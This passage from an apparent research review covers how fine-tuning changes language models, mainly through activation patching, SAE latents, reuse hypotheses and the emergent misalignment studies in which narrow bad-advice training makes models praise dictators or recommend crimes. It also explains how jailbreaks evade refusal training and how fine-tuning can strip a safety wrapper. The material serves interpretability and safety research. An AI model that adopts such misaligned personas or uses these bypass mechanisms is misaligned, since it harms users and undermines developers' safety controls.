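Suppose the researchers replace the activations at layer l for every token. The patched model then runs layers 1 to l of the reference model, followed by the remaining layers of the updated model. The share of the lost behaviour that comes back is

R(l) = [B(patched at l) − B(updated)] / [B(reference) − B(updated)]

where B is the rate of urgent-care advice. Before the first layer, R is 0 because nothing has been replaced. After the last layer it is 1, because the patched model's whole computation now comes from the reference model. R therefore has to rise from 0 to 1 somewhere, whatever the mechanism. A high value at a late layer is unsurprising, and the useful information is where the rise occurs.

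Ciaperoni and colleagues recognise the problem at the last layer. In three larger models, the activations were least similar there, but the researchers rejected that layer because patching it "trivially reproduces the reference outputs". Much the same is true of layer 22, because a patch there carries over the results of 22 of the reference model's 24 layers. If fine-tuning had changed nothing relevant in the last two layers, patching every token at layer 22 would restore all 18.3 points. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove the equivalent result for patches between two prompts in one model, showing that replacing all the activations at any layer has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole prompt.

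The observed recovery of 11.8 points is therefore no more than expected. The shortfall from full recovery may be due to chance, since the interval includes full recovery, or the last two layers may contribute to the bad advice.

Sharma and Trivedi patched each layer in turn in two larger Qwen2.5 models trained on bad medical advice, replacing the activations at every token. Patching a layer about 40% of the way through the network cut misaligned answers to open-ended questions almost to zero, as did patching any later layer. The quality of the medical advice also rose to a plateau. If patching follows this pattern, a patch at layer 22 of 24 would work well even if the important changes were all in the first ten layers.

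The control at layer 3 is inconclusive because that layer comes before the rise. It shows that layers 4 to 24 of the updated model can produce bad advice without its first three layers. The reverse patch shows that layers 1 to 22 can do so without the last two. Together, these results suggest that most of the change lies in layers 4 to 22, 19 of the model's 24 layers.

The patched placebo has a similar weakness as a control. Patching changed its rate of urgent-care advice from 36.6% to 28.0%, close to the reference model's 29.0%. Ciaperoni and colleagues take the lack of an increase as evidence that the effect is specific to the harmful training. But the drop, though not statistically significant, is what we would expect if a late patch makes any fine-tuned model behave like the reference model.

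Two of the larger models provide better evidence of location. The researchers patched layer 13 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 13 of 36 in Qwen3-4B. Judged safety returned almost to the reference level in both, although 19 and 23 fine-tuned layers, respectively, still ran after the patch. Those later layers evidently could not bring back the bad advice by themselves.

### Which tokens did the patch replace?

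At each generation step, Ciaperoni and colleagues recomputed the reference model's activations for the prompt and all the text generated so far, then substituted them at the chosen layer. This suggests that they replaced every token's activations, but the description would also fit replacing only the latest token's. In that case, the last two layers could still have used the bad-advice model's activations for all the earlier tokens.

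The choice of token positions can change the result of patching. When Sharma and Trivedi replaced only the prompt's activations in Qwen2.5-7B, the repair worked at layers 10 to 18 of 28. At deeper layers most of the misalignment returned, whereas replacing the activations at every token kept it at zero. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares a base model with its instruction-tuned version on summaries of textbooks. In the OLMo 2 models, copying activations at the summary's tokens did not transfer the difference between the versions at any layer, but copying them at the tokens after the summary did from layer 12 onward. A patching result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the token positions as well as the layer.

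A patch can also copy in the answer itself. Sharma and Trivedi studied models that other researchers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge of biology. One of them answered 31% of multiple-choice questions correctly, and copying in the original model's activations at layer 7 raised this to 66%. To test whether the patch had made the model's own knowledge usable or had supplied the answer, they gave the original model the same questions with the answers in a different order and copied in its activations from those. The patched model chose the letter that was correct for the reordered question 64% of the time, and the letter that was correct for its own question only 12% of the time. The original model had therefore supplied the answer, and the patched model's later layers had passed it on. The reference model's activations at layer 22 of 24 may likewise already contain its recommendation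 of an ambulance.

### Locating the change more finely

Replacing all the activations at one layer also replaces the results of every earlier layer, so the effect of the patch includes whatever those earlier layers contributed. *Alignment is Localized* (2025), for example, treats this whole effect as the patched layer's causal contribution to a preference-tuned model's behaviour.

Researchers can avoid this by replacing only a short run of layers and keeping the updated model's layers before and after it. Sharma and Trivedi did this to study refusals in the chat version of Llama-2-7B. Replacing up to four consecutive layers with the base model's had almost no effect, and the model still refused at least 94% of harmful requests. Replacing layers 3 to 10 reduced refusals to 33%, while replacing eight layers starting at layer 14 or later left them at 97%. The refusals thus depended on several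 early and middle layers together.

Even this method shows only where a difference affects the output, and training may have stored the difference elsewhere. *Weight Patching* (2026) makes this distinction and patches the weights to look for the source. After a LoRA fine-tune, a simple version of the test would be to switch off the added weights in one layer at a time.

An exploratory post on the forum LessWrong, *function vectors as a model diffing tool*, divided a bad-advice version of Qwen2.5-7B into 1,008 components. A step-by-step search then selected 17 attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, in layers 12 to 19. Copying the clean model's activations at those heads into the bad-advice model made 27 of 36 new answers safe, compared with 3 before the patch and 30 for the clean model. Patching 17 random components had less than a fifth of the effect on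 a multiple-choice measure. This finding is much more specific than one from patching a whole late layer, but it comes from one training run and a small set of questions.

The components that fine-tuning had altered most were not the ones that restored safe behaviour (rank correlation −0.17). Sharma and Trivedi likewise found that the size of weight changes did not reliably predict the depth at which a patch reversed a behaviour.

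### Removing a behaviour is easier than installing it

The same post describes a test of a single direction, the average difference between the bad-advice model and the clean one. Removing this direction from the bad-advice model raised the number of safe answers from 1 to 6 out of 15. Adding it to the clean model reduced the number from 14 to 9, but adding a random direction of the same size also reduced it, to 12. The clean model gave two unsafe answers with the real direction and one with the random direction. The direction therefore accounts for part of the behaviour, but there is little evidence that it can produce it alone.

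The written answers showed that the direction had not installed the bad behaviour, but from token probabilities the author would have concluded that it had done so almost perfectly. On multiple-choice questions, adding the direction cut the clean model's preference for safe answers from 25.1 logits to −0.2, while the random direction cut it only to 19.9.

Whole-layer patches can have the same asymmetry. Sharma and Trivedi removed emergent misalignment by replacing the first 10 to 17 layers of the fine-tuned model with the original ones, but they needed most of the fine-tuned layers to install it in the original model. They therefore warn that a successful repair does not prove where the misalignment is located, since the later layers may be unable to overcome the original model's activations. Ciaperoni and colleagues installed the bad advice with their reverse patch, but it used 22 of the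 24 fine-tuned layers.

### What a placebo can rule out

The choice of placebo determines which alternative explanations remain. Here the placebo model was trained on correct medical advice, so both it and the bad-advice model were trained on medical content. The 25.8-point gap between them (95% interval 14.0 to 37.6) is therefore good evidence that the bad content, rather than medical fine-tuning in general, caused the fall in urgent-care advice.

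In a separate experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, Ciaperoni and colleagues used a placebo trained on creative writing, which controls only for the effect of fine-tuning itself. They added "but it's probably something serious" to each urgent prompt. The reference model then recommended urgent care more often, by 2.2 to 17.2 points. The bad-advice model's rate barely changed, rising from 2.2% to 3.2%. Without a placebo, an investigator would probably have concluded that training on bad medical advice made the model insensitive to the warning.

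But the creative-writing placebo did not react significantly either. The researchers conclude that the loss of sensitivity was not specific to the medical training, but their data are too imprecise to support this. The interval for the placebo's reaction runs from −4.3 to 12.9 points, so it may have reacted about as much as the reference model did. The experiment shows that the comparison with the reference model was insufficient, but it does not establish the right explanation.

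### Tracing the change to training examples

Patching does not show which training examples caused the shift. For that, Ciaperoni and colleagues used a training-data attribution method called Grad-Cosine. For any piece of text, they computed the gradient, which lists how much a slight increase in each LoRA weight would raise the model's loss on that text. A lower loss means that the model finds the text more likely. With g(z) as the gradient for a training example z and g(q) as the gradient for a bad reply q, the score is

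score(z, q) = g(z)·g(q) / (‖g(z)‖ × ‖g(q)‖)

A small training step on z changes the weights by −η × g(z), where η is the step size and g(z) is the gradient of the loss on z. This changes the loss on q by about −η × g(z)·g(q). If the dot product g(z)·g(q) is positive, learning from z also made q more likely. Dividing the dot product by the lengths of both gradients prevents examples with unusually large gradients from dominating the ranking. If g(q) is (3, 4), an example with gradient (6, 8) scores 1 and an example with gradient (4, −3) scores 0.

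The examples with the highest scores described various urgent symptoms and advised people to delay seeking help. This advice is a plausible source of the shift, and developers can remove the examples that contain it. The result would be more informative if such advice were rare among low-scoring examples, since a dataset of bad medical advice may contain a lot of it.

A gradient score also describes only one small training step, while fine-tuning consists of many. Removing a high-scoring example might change nothing if hundreds of others have the same effect. Barez and colleagues also cover methods that follow the whole course of training or retrain the model on different subsets of the data. These methods need more compute but come closer to measuring the examples' real effect. Researchers could test the ranking directly by retraining one model without the highest-scoring examples and another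 without the same number of randomly chosen examples, then comparing the two.

The placebo already provides some evidence of this kind, because the researchers changed the data. It supports the claim that bad advice caused the shift, while Grad-Cosine only suggests which pieces of advice were responsible.

### Several explanations can pass the same tests

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual standards of evidence lead to a single explanation. They trained networks on logical functions such as XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The networks were so small that the researchers could check a very large number of candidate explanations.

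In a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, the researchers found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly when isolated from the rest. On average, each circuit had about 536 valid interpretations as a sequence of logic gates. The researchers also searched the network for parts that matched two different XOR algorithms, and found perfect matches for both, in 159 places altogether. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000.

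These networks are very different from language models, and training them on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might be smaller in real models, but argue that anyone who believes this should show why. The medical-advice experiment suggests that the problem persists in real models. If recovery levels off midway through a network, every later layer passes the patching test, so a researcher could name any of them as the location of the change.

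Méloux and colleagues also discuss whether an explanation has to be unique. If the aim is to predict or control a model, several explanations may work equally well. A developer choosing between two explanations that lead to the same repair has little reason to care which is correct. The choice matters if they predict different results from the next fine-tune, but the developer can then run that fine-tune to see which prediction fails.

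### Interventions can use pathways that the model does not

The other general objection is that an intervention may change behaviour through a mechanism that neither model normally uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can happen when researchers patch only one direction of an activation. They studied two prompts in one model, but the same arithmetic applies to two models.

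For example, an activation might consist of two numbers, (0, 0) in the reference model and (4, 0) in the updated model. The first number differs between the models, but no later layer uses it. The second controls the medical advice and is the same in both.

| What is copied into the reference model | Result | Change in the number that controls advice |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | (4, 0) | 0 |
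| Only the part along (1, 1)/√2 | (2, 2) | +2 |
| Only the part along (1, −1)/√2 | (2, −2) | −2 |

Copying the whole activation does not change the advice. This is the correct result, because the difference between the models does not matter here. Copying only the part along (1, 1)/√2 does change the advice, because the patch activates a pathway that was dormant in both models. A researcher might wrongly conclude that this direction caused the shift.

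Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in a real language model, in a layer that contributes almost nothing to the task they studied. A search for large effects can easily select such directions. They also found a direction elsewhere in the model that did represent the relevant information, and confirmed this with further experiments on the components that write and read it. They consider the risk lower for directions in the main activation that passes from layer to layer.

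Tanyel and Ayvaz propose comparing the effect of a direction with the effect of the whole activation. In the table, the two partial effects cancel out and add up to the effect of the whole patch. They prove that partial effects approximately add up to the whole effect whenever the differences are small. So if a direction has a larger effect than the whole activation, the rest of the activation must have the opposite effect. In published work, a direction for sentiment scored 109.8% on a scale where the whole activation scores 100%. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions to match the model's own effect instead of maximising it, most of the excess disappeared.

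Méloux and colleagues report that Wu and colleagues replied with a practical defence of the search method, arguing that a direction is useful if it lets researchers predict and control a model's behaviour, even if it misrepresents how the model works. This is a reasonable argument for using the direction to repair a model. It is less convincing for predicting the effects of later fine-tuning, which will presumably act on the pathways the model actually uses.

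Patching whole activations avoids the problem of artificial directions, since one of the models computed the values. But it still combines layers that were never trained together, and *Represented but misread* shows what can result. Copying some of the instruction-tuned model's activations into a base model at layer 12 lowered the base model's score to −0.48, although the instruction-tuned model scored −0.04. The patch changed the score by more than the whole difference between the two models, so it cannot have simply transferred that difference.

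## Does fine-tuning create new mechanisms or adjust existing ones?

Patching can show which layers carry a behaviour change, but it cannot distinguish between two hypotheses about what training changed there. One is that fine-tuning creates representations and computations that the reference model lacked. The other, the reuse hypothesis, is that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing ones become active and how much they affect the output.

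The difference matters to an auditor. If fine-tuning only adjusts existing mechanisms, a harmful behaviour that no longer appears in a model's replies may only be suppressed and could return, but an SAE trained on the reference model would still describe the updated one well. If fine-tuning creates new mechanisms, that SAE could miss them.

### The wrapper hypothesis

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on artificial tasks so that they would know exactly what a model could do before fine-tuning. In the main task, the model counted how often a given letter appeared in a string. In one version, 99.9% of the counting questions in pre-training were about a and 0.1% were about b. The researchers then fine-tuned the model to count b, using strings that always contained one more b than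 a. The model could therefore answer correctly by counting a and adding one, without learning to count b.

After this fine-tuning, the model did badly when asked to count a's, but it still had the ability. Removing 5 to 15 neurons restored its performance and made it worse at counting b's. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, could still recover the number of a's. Jain and colleagues call the added step a wrapper. If f(x) is the number of a's in string x, the fine-tuned model computes g(f(x)), where the wrapper g adds one.

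They also retrained the fine-tuned models on the original task, counting a, to see how quickly the old ability came back. A small model might learn this task quickly even if it had never done it before, so they included a control model that had counted b from the start. The control took about 4,500 steps to reach perfect accuracy. Models that had often counted both letters in pre-training took 100 to 1,000 steps. But models that had seldom counted b in pre-training, in which the pruning test had found wrappers, took about 3,000 steps, only a third fewer than the control.

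The result also depended on using a small learning rate. In a related experiment, the researchers compiled a counting program into a model's weights. Fine-tuning that model with a larger learning rate, on data without the add-one shortcut, did change which letters it attended to.

A more realistic test used language models trained on simple children's stories. The researchers taught models to write stories with features such as plot twists, then fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. One fine-tuned model still put a twist in 12% of its stories, the same share as a control that had seen no twists in pre-training. After 30 steps of training on stories with twists, the share rose to 56% for the fine-tuned model and 31% for the control. After 300 steps, it was 69% for the fine-tuned model and 44% for the control. The samples were probably small, since nearly all the published percentages are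 multiples of one sixteenth. But the training loss also suggests that the fine-tuned models relearned twists more easily, since it fell quickly in those models and never fell as low in the controls.

Jain and colleagues conclude that people could remove a model's safety wrapper by fine-tuning it on an unrelated task. Their experiments did not test this, because they retrained the models on the suppressed behaviour itself. The conclusion fits the many cases in which fine-tuning on harmless data has made models refuse less.

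### How safety fine-tuning separates safe from unsafe requests

Whether a request is dangerous often depends on a combination of words. "Design a bomb" is unsafe, but "Design a cycle" and "Provide the history of bombs" are not. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, built artificial data with this structure. Each prompt combined a task (a rule for replacing tokens with other tokens) with a text generated from a grammar, and only certain combinations counted as unsafe. The researchers trained small models to carry out the tasks, then fine-tuned them to answer unsafe combinations with a special "null" token, which represented refusal.

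They compared the weights before and after this second step, concentrating on the feed-forward blocks (also called MLPs) of the last two layers. The weight change ΔW responded strongly to unsafe inputs and hardly at all to safe ones. Its output also lay mostly in directions that the original matrix W could not produce. A toy version has a W that copies the first of two numbers and a ΔW that doubles the second:

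| Prompt | Input x | Wx | ΔWx | New output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | (3, 0) | (3, 0) | (0, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Unsafe | (3, 1) | (3, 0) | (0, 2) | (3, 2) |
| Unsafe but disguised | (3, 0.1) | (3, 0) | (0, 0.2) | (3, 0.2) |

Before safety training, all three prompts give the same output. Afterwards, the unsafe prompt's output has a second number that the rest of the model can use to trigger a refusal. Across many prompts, the activations form two clusters, one for safe requests and one for unsafe ones. The disguised prompt is a jailbreak, meaning a prompt written to get round safety training. It works because its activations resemble a safe prompt's, so ΔW adds almost nothing. In the artificial setting, the most effective type of jailbreak succeeded 97.2% of the time against one of the safety-trained models.

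The researchers also added more than the full ΔW to the original weights. This made the model trained by ordinary supervised fine-tuning more resistant to jailbreaks and preserved its performance on safe prompts, which is good evidence that ΔW controls refusal.

In the toy example, the original response (the 3) survives safety training, as the wrapper hypothesis predicts. But the original matrix could not have produced the second number. Safety training therefore seems to have kept the old ability and added a small new component on top of it, so both hypotheses can be partly right about the same model. For an auditor worried about dangerous abilities, the surviving ability matters more than the new component.

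Jain and colleagues found similar clusters in the chat versions of Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B. But they compared the chat models with the pre-trained models, so the differences include the effects of all of Meta's chat-tuning, not just the safety training.

### Old latents in new roles

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested the reuse hypothesis in *Feature Drift* on six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They trained SAEs only on the base models, then measured how well those SAEs reconstructed the chat models' activations. Switching from web text to conversations increased the unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2–3%. SAEs trained directly on the chat models did about 9% better than the transferred ones, despite using only a quarter as much training text.

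Good reconstruction might just mean that the two models' activations are nearly identical. The researchers therefore looked only at tokens where the activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, which made up about 13–17% of the total, depending on the layer. For each one they computed

ER = ‖h′ − SAE(h′)‖² / ‖h′ − h‖²

where h is the base model's activation and h′ the chat model's. A ratio below 1 means that the SAE's reconstruction is closer to h′ than h is, and the ratios ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. The two models also used different latents at these tokens. Of all the latents active in either model, only 10–50% were active in both. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift: the concepts stay the same, but fine-tuning changes when they are active.

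These measurements don't rule out new concepts, since a ratio of 0.3 to 0.7 means that the SAE's error is still a sizeable fraction of the difference between the models. Some of that error would also occur in the base model, because no SAE is perfect, but some could come from directions that chat-tuning created. The crosscoder results on Gemma 2 2B are similarly ambiguous, because the chat-specific latents may represent old concepts in new places.

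The interventions on refusal are stronger evidence. In Gemma 2 2B, the researchers computed a refusal direction as the difference between the chat model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. They picked the 64 latents in the base model's SAE that responded most selectively to harmful instructions in the chat model, and combined them to approximate that direction. They did the same with the 64 latents that responded most selectively in the base model. The two sets shared only five latents.

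| | Latents chosen in chat model | Latents chosen in base model |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity to refusal direction | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Safe replies to harmful requests after removing the approximation (about 100% before) | About 10% | About 70% |
| Refusals of harmless requests after adding it | About 50% | Under 5% |

Latents that existed before chat-tuning are therefore enough to switch refusal off, and often enough to switch it on. But a cosine similarity of 0.51 means they account for only about a quarter of the refusal direction's squared length. The rest may be other old latents or something new. Galichin and colleagues ran this causal test on one small model and one behaviour.

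A base-model SAE can also make reuse look more widespread than it is. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on four tasks and used existing SAEs to compare the fine-tuned models with the original. After training on a logic dataset, the raw activations at layer 22 had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the originals, but the SAE latent activations had a similarity of only 0.56. Fine-tuning also switched latents unrelated to the task on or off. This resembles feature drift, but SAEs with no latents for new directions would have shown drift even if training had created new directions.

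### Rebuilding a reasoning model from its base model

A different test is to try to reproduce the updated model using only parts of the reference model. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, did this with nine reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. Their method, constructive model diffing, has three stages:

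1. Train a very small SAE, with 5 to 15 latents, on the average activation of each sentence in the reasoning model's chains of thought. Each latent becomes a category of reasoning step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal.
2. For each category, find a vector that makes the base model take that kind of step. To do this, run the reasoning model's text through the base model, find the tokens where the two models' predictions disagree, and train the vector to make the reasoning model's choice more likely. A small network learns how strongly to apply it.
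3. Let the base model write an answer. Whenever the two models disagree about the next token, use the SAE to identify the category and add its vector to the base model's activations.

In the resulting hybrid, the base model does the reasoning and the reasoning model determines when each kind of step is needed. The researchers measured the hybrid's recovery, the share of the reasoning model's accuracy gain that it reproduced.

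Recovery averaged about 76% over three sets of mathematics problems for the four models trained purely by reinforcement learning, although the hybrids applied a vector at only about 5–12% of tokens. Venhoff and colleagues report an average of 11% for models trained by distillation (here, supervised fine-tuning on another model's chains of thought), but that average includes QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training. The four purely distilled models average about 8%.

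Three of the reasoning models started from the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, which makes them the fairest comparison:

| Reasoning model | Training | GSM8K (school maths) | MATH500 (harder) | Other MATH problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 94% | 60% | 49% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 32% | 15% | 13% |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 29% | 14% | 16% |

A single vector is too simple to contain a procedure for checking a calculation, so it presumably triggers one that the base model already has. Control experiments support this. The hybrid did worse than the base model when random directions replaced the trained vectors. Recovery fell from about 77% to between 20% and 28% when the positions were right but the categories were random.

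However, the hybrid consults the reasoning model at every token, and just knowing where a better model would write something different helps. The 20–28% recovery with random categories is a rough measure of how much. Recovery on harder problems was also only about half for the two larger models trained by reinforcement learning, which leaves a good deal unexplained. The low figures for distillation could mean that it creates new mechanisms, or just that single vectors imitate its effects poorly, as Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge.

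Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Thinking Sparks!* by comparing the attention heads that mattered most for mathematics before and after training. Supervised fine-tuning and distillation made many additional heads important, and most of these stayed important, while reinforcement learning did so for only a few heads and kept replacing them with others. These heads all existed before training, which only made them more important. The causal evidence is mixed. Switching off some of these heads in a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters lowered its score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem out of 30. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the same procedure raised the score from 40.0% to 53.3%.

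### Can reinforcement learning add new abilities?

Much of the apparent gain from a short run of reinforcement learning can come from formatting. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, trained one SAE on activations from a small Qwen model and all its checkpoints, so that its latents could include concepts that appeared only during training. About ten latents changed substantially. Those that grew stronger mostly concerned layout and notation, such as paragraph breaks and arithmetic symbols. Adding their directions to the original model raised the share of answers that were both correct and properly formatted from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the trained model's 17.5%. The share that were correct regardless of format changed much less.

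When the researchers trained the model for another 2,000 steps, the share of correct answers in any format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, so longer training did improve the reasoning. They also found latents that the model needed for arithmetic, but adding these to the original model recovered little of the gain.

Researchers often test whether an ability is new by giving the base model many attempts at each problem. A model that solves a problem in 2% of single attempts has a 73% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. Du and colleagues took 29 problems that a mathematics model solved only after reinforcement learning, and the base model solved all of them within 64 attempts. However, these problems were not very hard for the base model, which had solved them in about 24% of single attempts on average.

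The best evidence for new abilities comes from tasks that combine skills. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues taught models two operations separately and found that reinforcement learning could then teach them to apply one to the result of the other. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports a conflicting result, that reinforcement learning helped only when earlier supervised training had included some combined problems.

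*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers an explanation: a model that never solves a task never earns a reward, so reinforcement learning gives it nothing to learn from. Three small models learned two operations almost perfectly. One operation moved the first digit of a five-digit string to the end, and the other added three to the first digit. The models solved none of 150 problems that required both, even with 64 attempts at each. Reinforcement learning left two of them at zero. The third had occasionally solved problems in the training set (6 out of 2,000), which earned it enough reward to start learning, and after training it succeeded on 48% of attempts.

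After Qu showed one of the failing models 100 combined examples, it solved 6% of problems per attempt, and reinforcement learning then raised this to 45%. The share it could solve within 64 attempts also rose, from 18% to 48%, so reinforcement learning did more than make common successes more reliable. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reports a similar result for a model trained to rewrite strings of symbols, which learned to solve problems that the original rarely solved even with many more attempts. On the mathematics benchmark *OMEGA* (2025), however, reinforcement learning improved individual skills, but accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that required a new strategy.

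These experiments measured only what the models could do, so they cannot show whether combining two old operations requires a new circuit or just a new way of activating existing ones.

### Where the reuse hypothesis is still untested

Researchers have tested whether fine-tuning reuses existing mechanisms by examining model internals, mainly after chat-tuning, refusal training and short reinforcement learning on mathematics, in models with at most 32 billion parameters. Emergent misalignment also seems to rely partly on latents that the base model already had. The evidence on distillation is mixed. None of these studies examined a model's internals after much longer reinforcement learning. However, Du and colleagues cite work by Liu and colleagues in which prolonged training extended the range of problems a model could solve.

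Fine-tuning most clearly adds something new when it teaches new facts. A base model cannot already contain the birthplace of a person invented after it was trained, so fine-tuning that teaches the birthplace must store new information. The model could still use existing mechanisms to retrieve it. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) used invented biographies to study how models combine remembered facts with information in the prompt. Reinforcement learning taught models to combine the two only after supervised fine-tuning had taught each skill separately. This is consistent with supervised training supplying new material and reinforcement learning organising it, but the evidence comes from the models' performance, not their internals.

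*Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, fine-tuning can teach a small network a feature absent from pre-training while preserving the useful features it already had. The number of examples needed grows only in proportion to the size of the input. The proof does not show how often this happens in language models, which have many more layers. Still, it does show that finding old mechanisms intact, as the wrapper experiments did, does not rule out new ones.

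## How well is emergent misalignment explained?

Emergent misalignment is the spread of harmful behaviour from narrow training to unrelated subjects. It is the most studied behaviour change that researchers first detected from outputs and then tried to explain. They have found directions inside several models that can be used to increase or reduce this behaviour, and at least some of these directions existed before fine-tuning. They still disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects.

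### The original finding

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with code that contained unrequested security flaws. The fine-tuned model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code.

A language model judged the answers for alignment and coherence, using much the same cut-offs as the later EMERGE benchmark. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that the result depends heavily on the questions. The rate was 20% on eight questions Betley and colleagues selected, but 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

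Most of the broad misalignment disappeared in a control model fine-tuned on almost the same code, but with requests explaining that the insecure code was for a security course. Insecure code alone is therefore not enough to cause the effect. The effect seems to depend on what the code implies about an assistant that gives it to an unsuspecting user.

This control is less reliable in smaller models. When Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on both datasets, the insecure-code versions gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time and the security-course versions 4.5–8.0%. In the EMERGE tests, insecure code had no average effect on answers to the standard questions. Many later studies use bad medical, financial or sports advice, which has a larger effect.

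### How OpenAI found the "toxic persona" latent

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the mechanism in GPT-4o. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to each. Fine-tuning on wrong answers in any field caused broad misalignment, but fine-tuning on correct answers did not. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect on o3-mini, a reasoning model. A reward carries far less information than a written example, so Wang and colleagues suggest that training drew on something the model already represented.

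Their search for that representation went as follows:

1. Train an SAE with 2.1 million latents on activations from the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model.
2. Run the model before and after fine-tuning on 44 prompts that might bring out misalignment, such as "If you were ruler of the world, what are some things you'd do?"
3. Rank the latents by how much their activity rises, averaged over nine misaligned models, and keep the top 1,000.
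4. Steer the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000. For the most effective latents, adjust the strength so that at most 10% of answers are incoherent.
5. Steer the misaligned models the other way and check that misalignment falls.
6. Interpret the remaining latents by reading the texts on which they are most active.

This left ten latents. The most effective was number 10 in the ranking, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" latent. In pre-training text, it was most active on the speech of morally questionable characters, and in chat data it responded to jailbreaks that tell the model to adopt a persona. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several other latents concerned sarcasm, including one for long passages of sarcastic bad advice.

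Wang and colleagues explain the spread by the many kinds of speaker a model learns to imitate during pre-training, some of whom are malicious. Fine-tuning that rewards bad medical advice strengthens the model's representation of a malicious speaker, because this makes such advice more likely. The same representation also affects answers on other subjects, such as money and politics, so the harm spreads. The misaligned o3-mini models sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning, which fits this account.

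Steering did more to identify these latents than ranking them by how much they rose. Nine latents rose more than the toxic persona latent, but none of them was among the final ten, and the last of the ten ranked 573rd. The largest internal changes would therefore have been a poor guide to the cause.

The toxic persona latent cannot be the whole mechanism either. Adding its direction made GPT-4o recommend illegal acts more often but did not make it state more falsehoods, even though the fine-tuned models did state more. Different datasets also produced different mixtures of bad behaviour, and no mixture matched the effect of any one latent.

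Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was an easy case. They already knew which behaviour they were looking for, could produce it at will, and were comparing models separated by a short training run.

### Weakened assistant latents

The earlier search covered only latents that became more active. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) repeats it with the 1,000 latents whose activity fell most. Many of the most effective were related to giving advice or answering questions. The latent with the largest fall was most active on the marker that opens the assistant's reply and on web pages that explain things in a tone like ChatGPT's. Steering with it brought the misalignment score below 1% in all the misaligned models while keeping incoherent answers below 1%.

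Suppressing these latents in the original GPT-4o, however, usually caused little misalignment. OpenAI concludes that the persona latents cause misalignment, while the assistant latents protect against it. If so, fine-tuning on bad advice both strengthens a malicious character and weakens the default one.

The repair is weaker evidence about the cause than it looks, because pushing a model hard towards its usual way of answering might override many kinds of unusual behaviour, whatever produced them. Suppressing the assistant latents has a modest effect, which suggests that their decline contributes to misalignment but does not produce it alone.

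### Testing the persona account in open models

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) ran a similar search in four open models. They compared each misaligned model with a placebo fine-tuned on good advice in the same field. From the latents whose activation rose most, they selected 126 with descriptions that suggested things like manipulation, mockery or jailbreaks. Of these, 25 caused misalignment when added individually.

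| Model | Most effective latent | Misaligned answers with steering | Highest rate from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62% | 35% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Prescriptive gender morality | 35% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Propagandistic praise | 25% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Machiavellian strategist | 16% | 25% |

A search that keeps whichever latents work will always find some, so it needs a control. In three of the models, Vetter and colleagues also steered with latents drawn at random from those that had increased most. These produced an average misalignment rate of at most 0.2%, compared with 2.2–4.6% for the selected latents. Strengthening latents that fine-tuning had weakened also reduced misalignment. In Llama, for example, boosting a latent for claims about the assistant's role cut the rate after training on bad medical advice from 22.9% to 1.7%.

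The table also shows that "evil persona" is too simple a name for what the latents represent. One of the strongest concerns how men and women should behave, and another concerns propaganda. Most of the effective latents relate to the pursuit of power and control.

Nadaf tested more directly whether misalignment uses existing representations, by extracting directions from Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful fine-tuning. The model processed the same reply twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Since the reply was identical, the difference in activations had to come from the description. Nadaf did this in four fields, and the resulting directions overlapped heavily.

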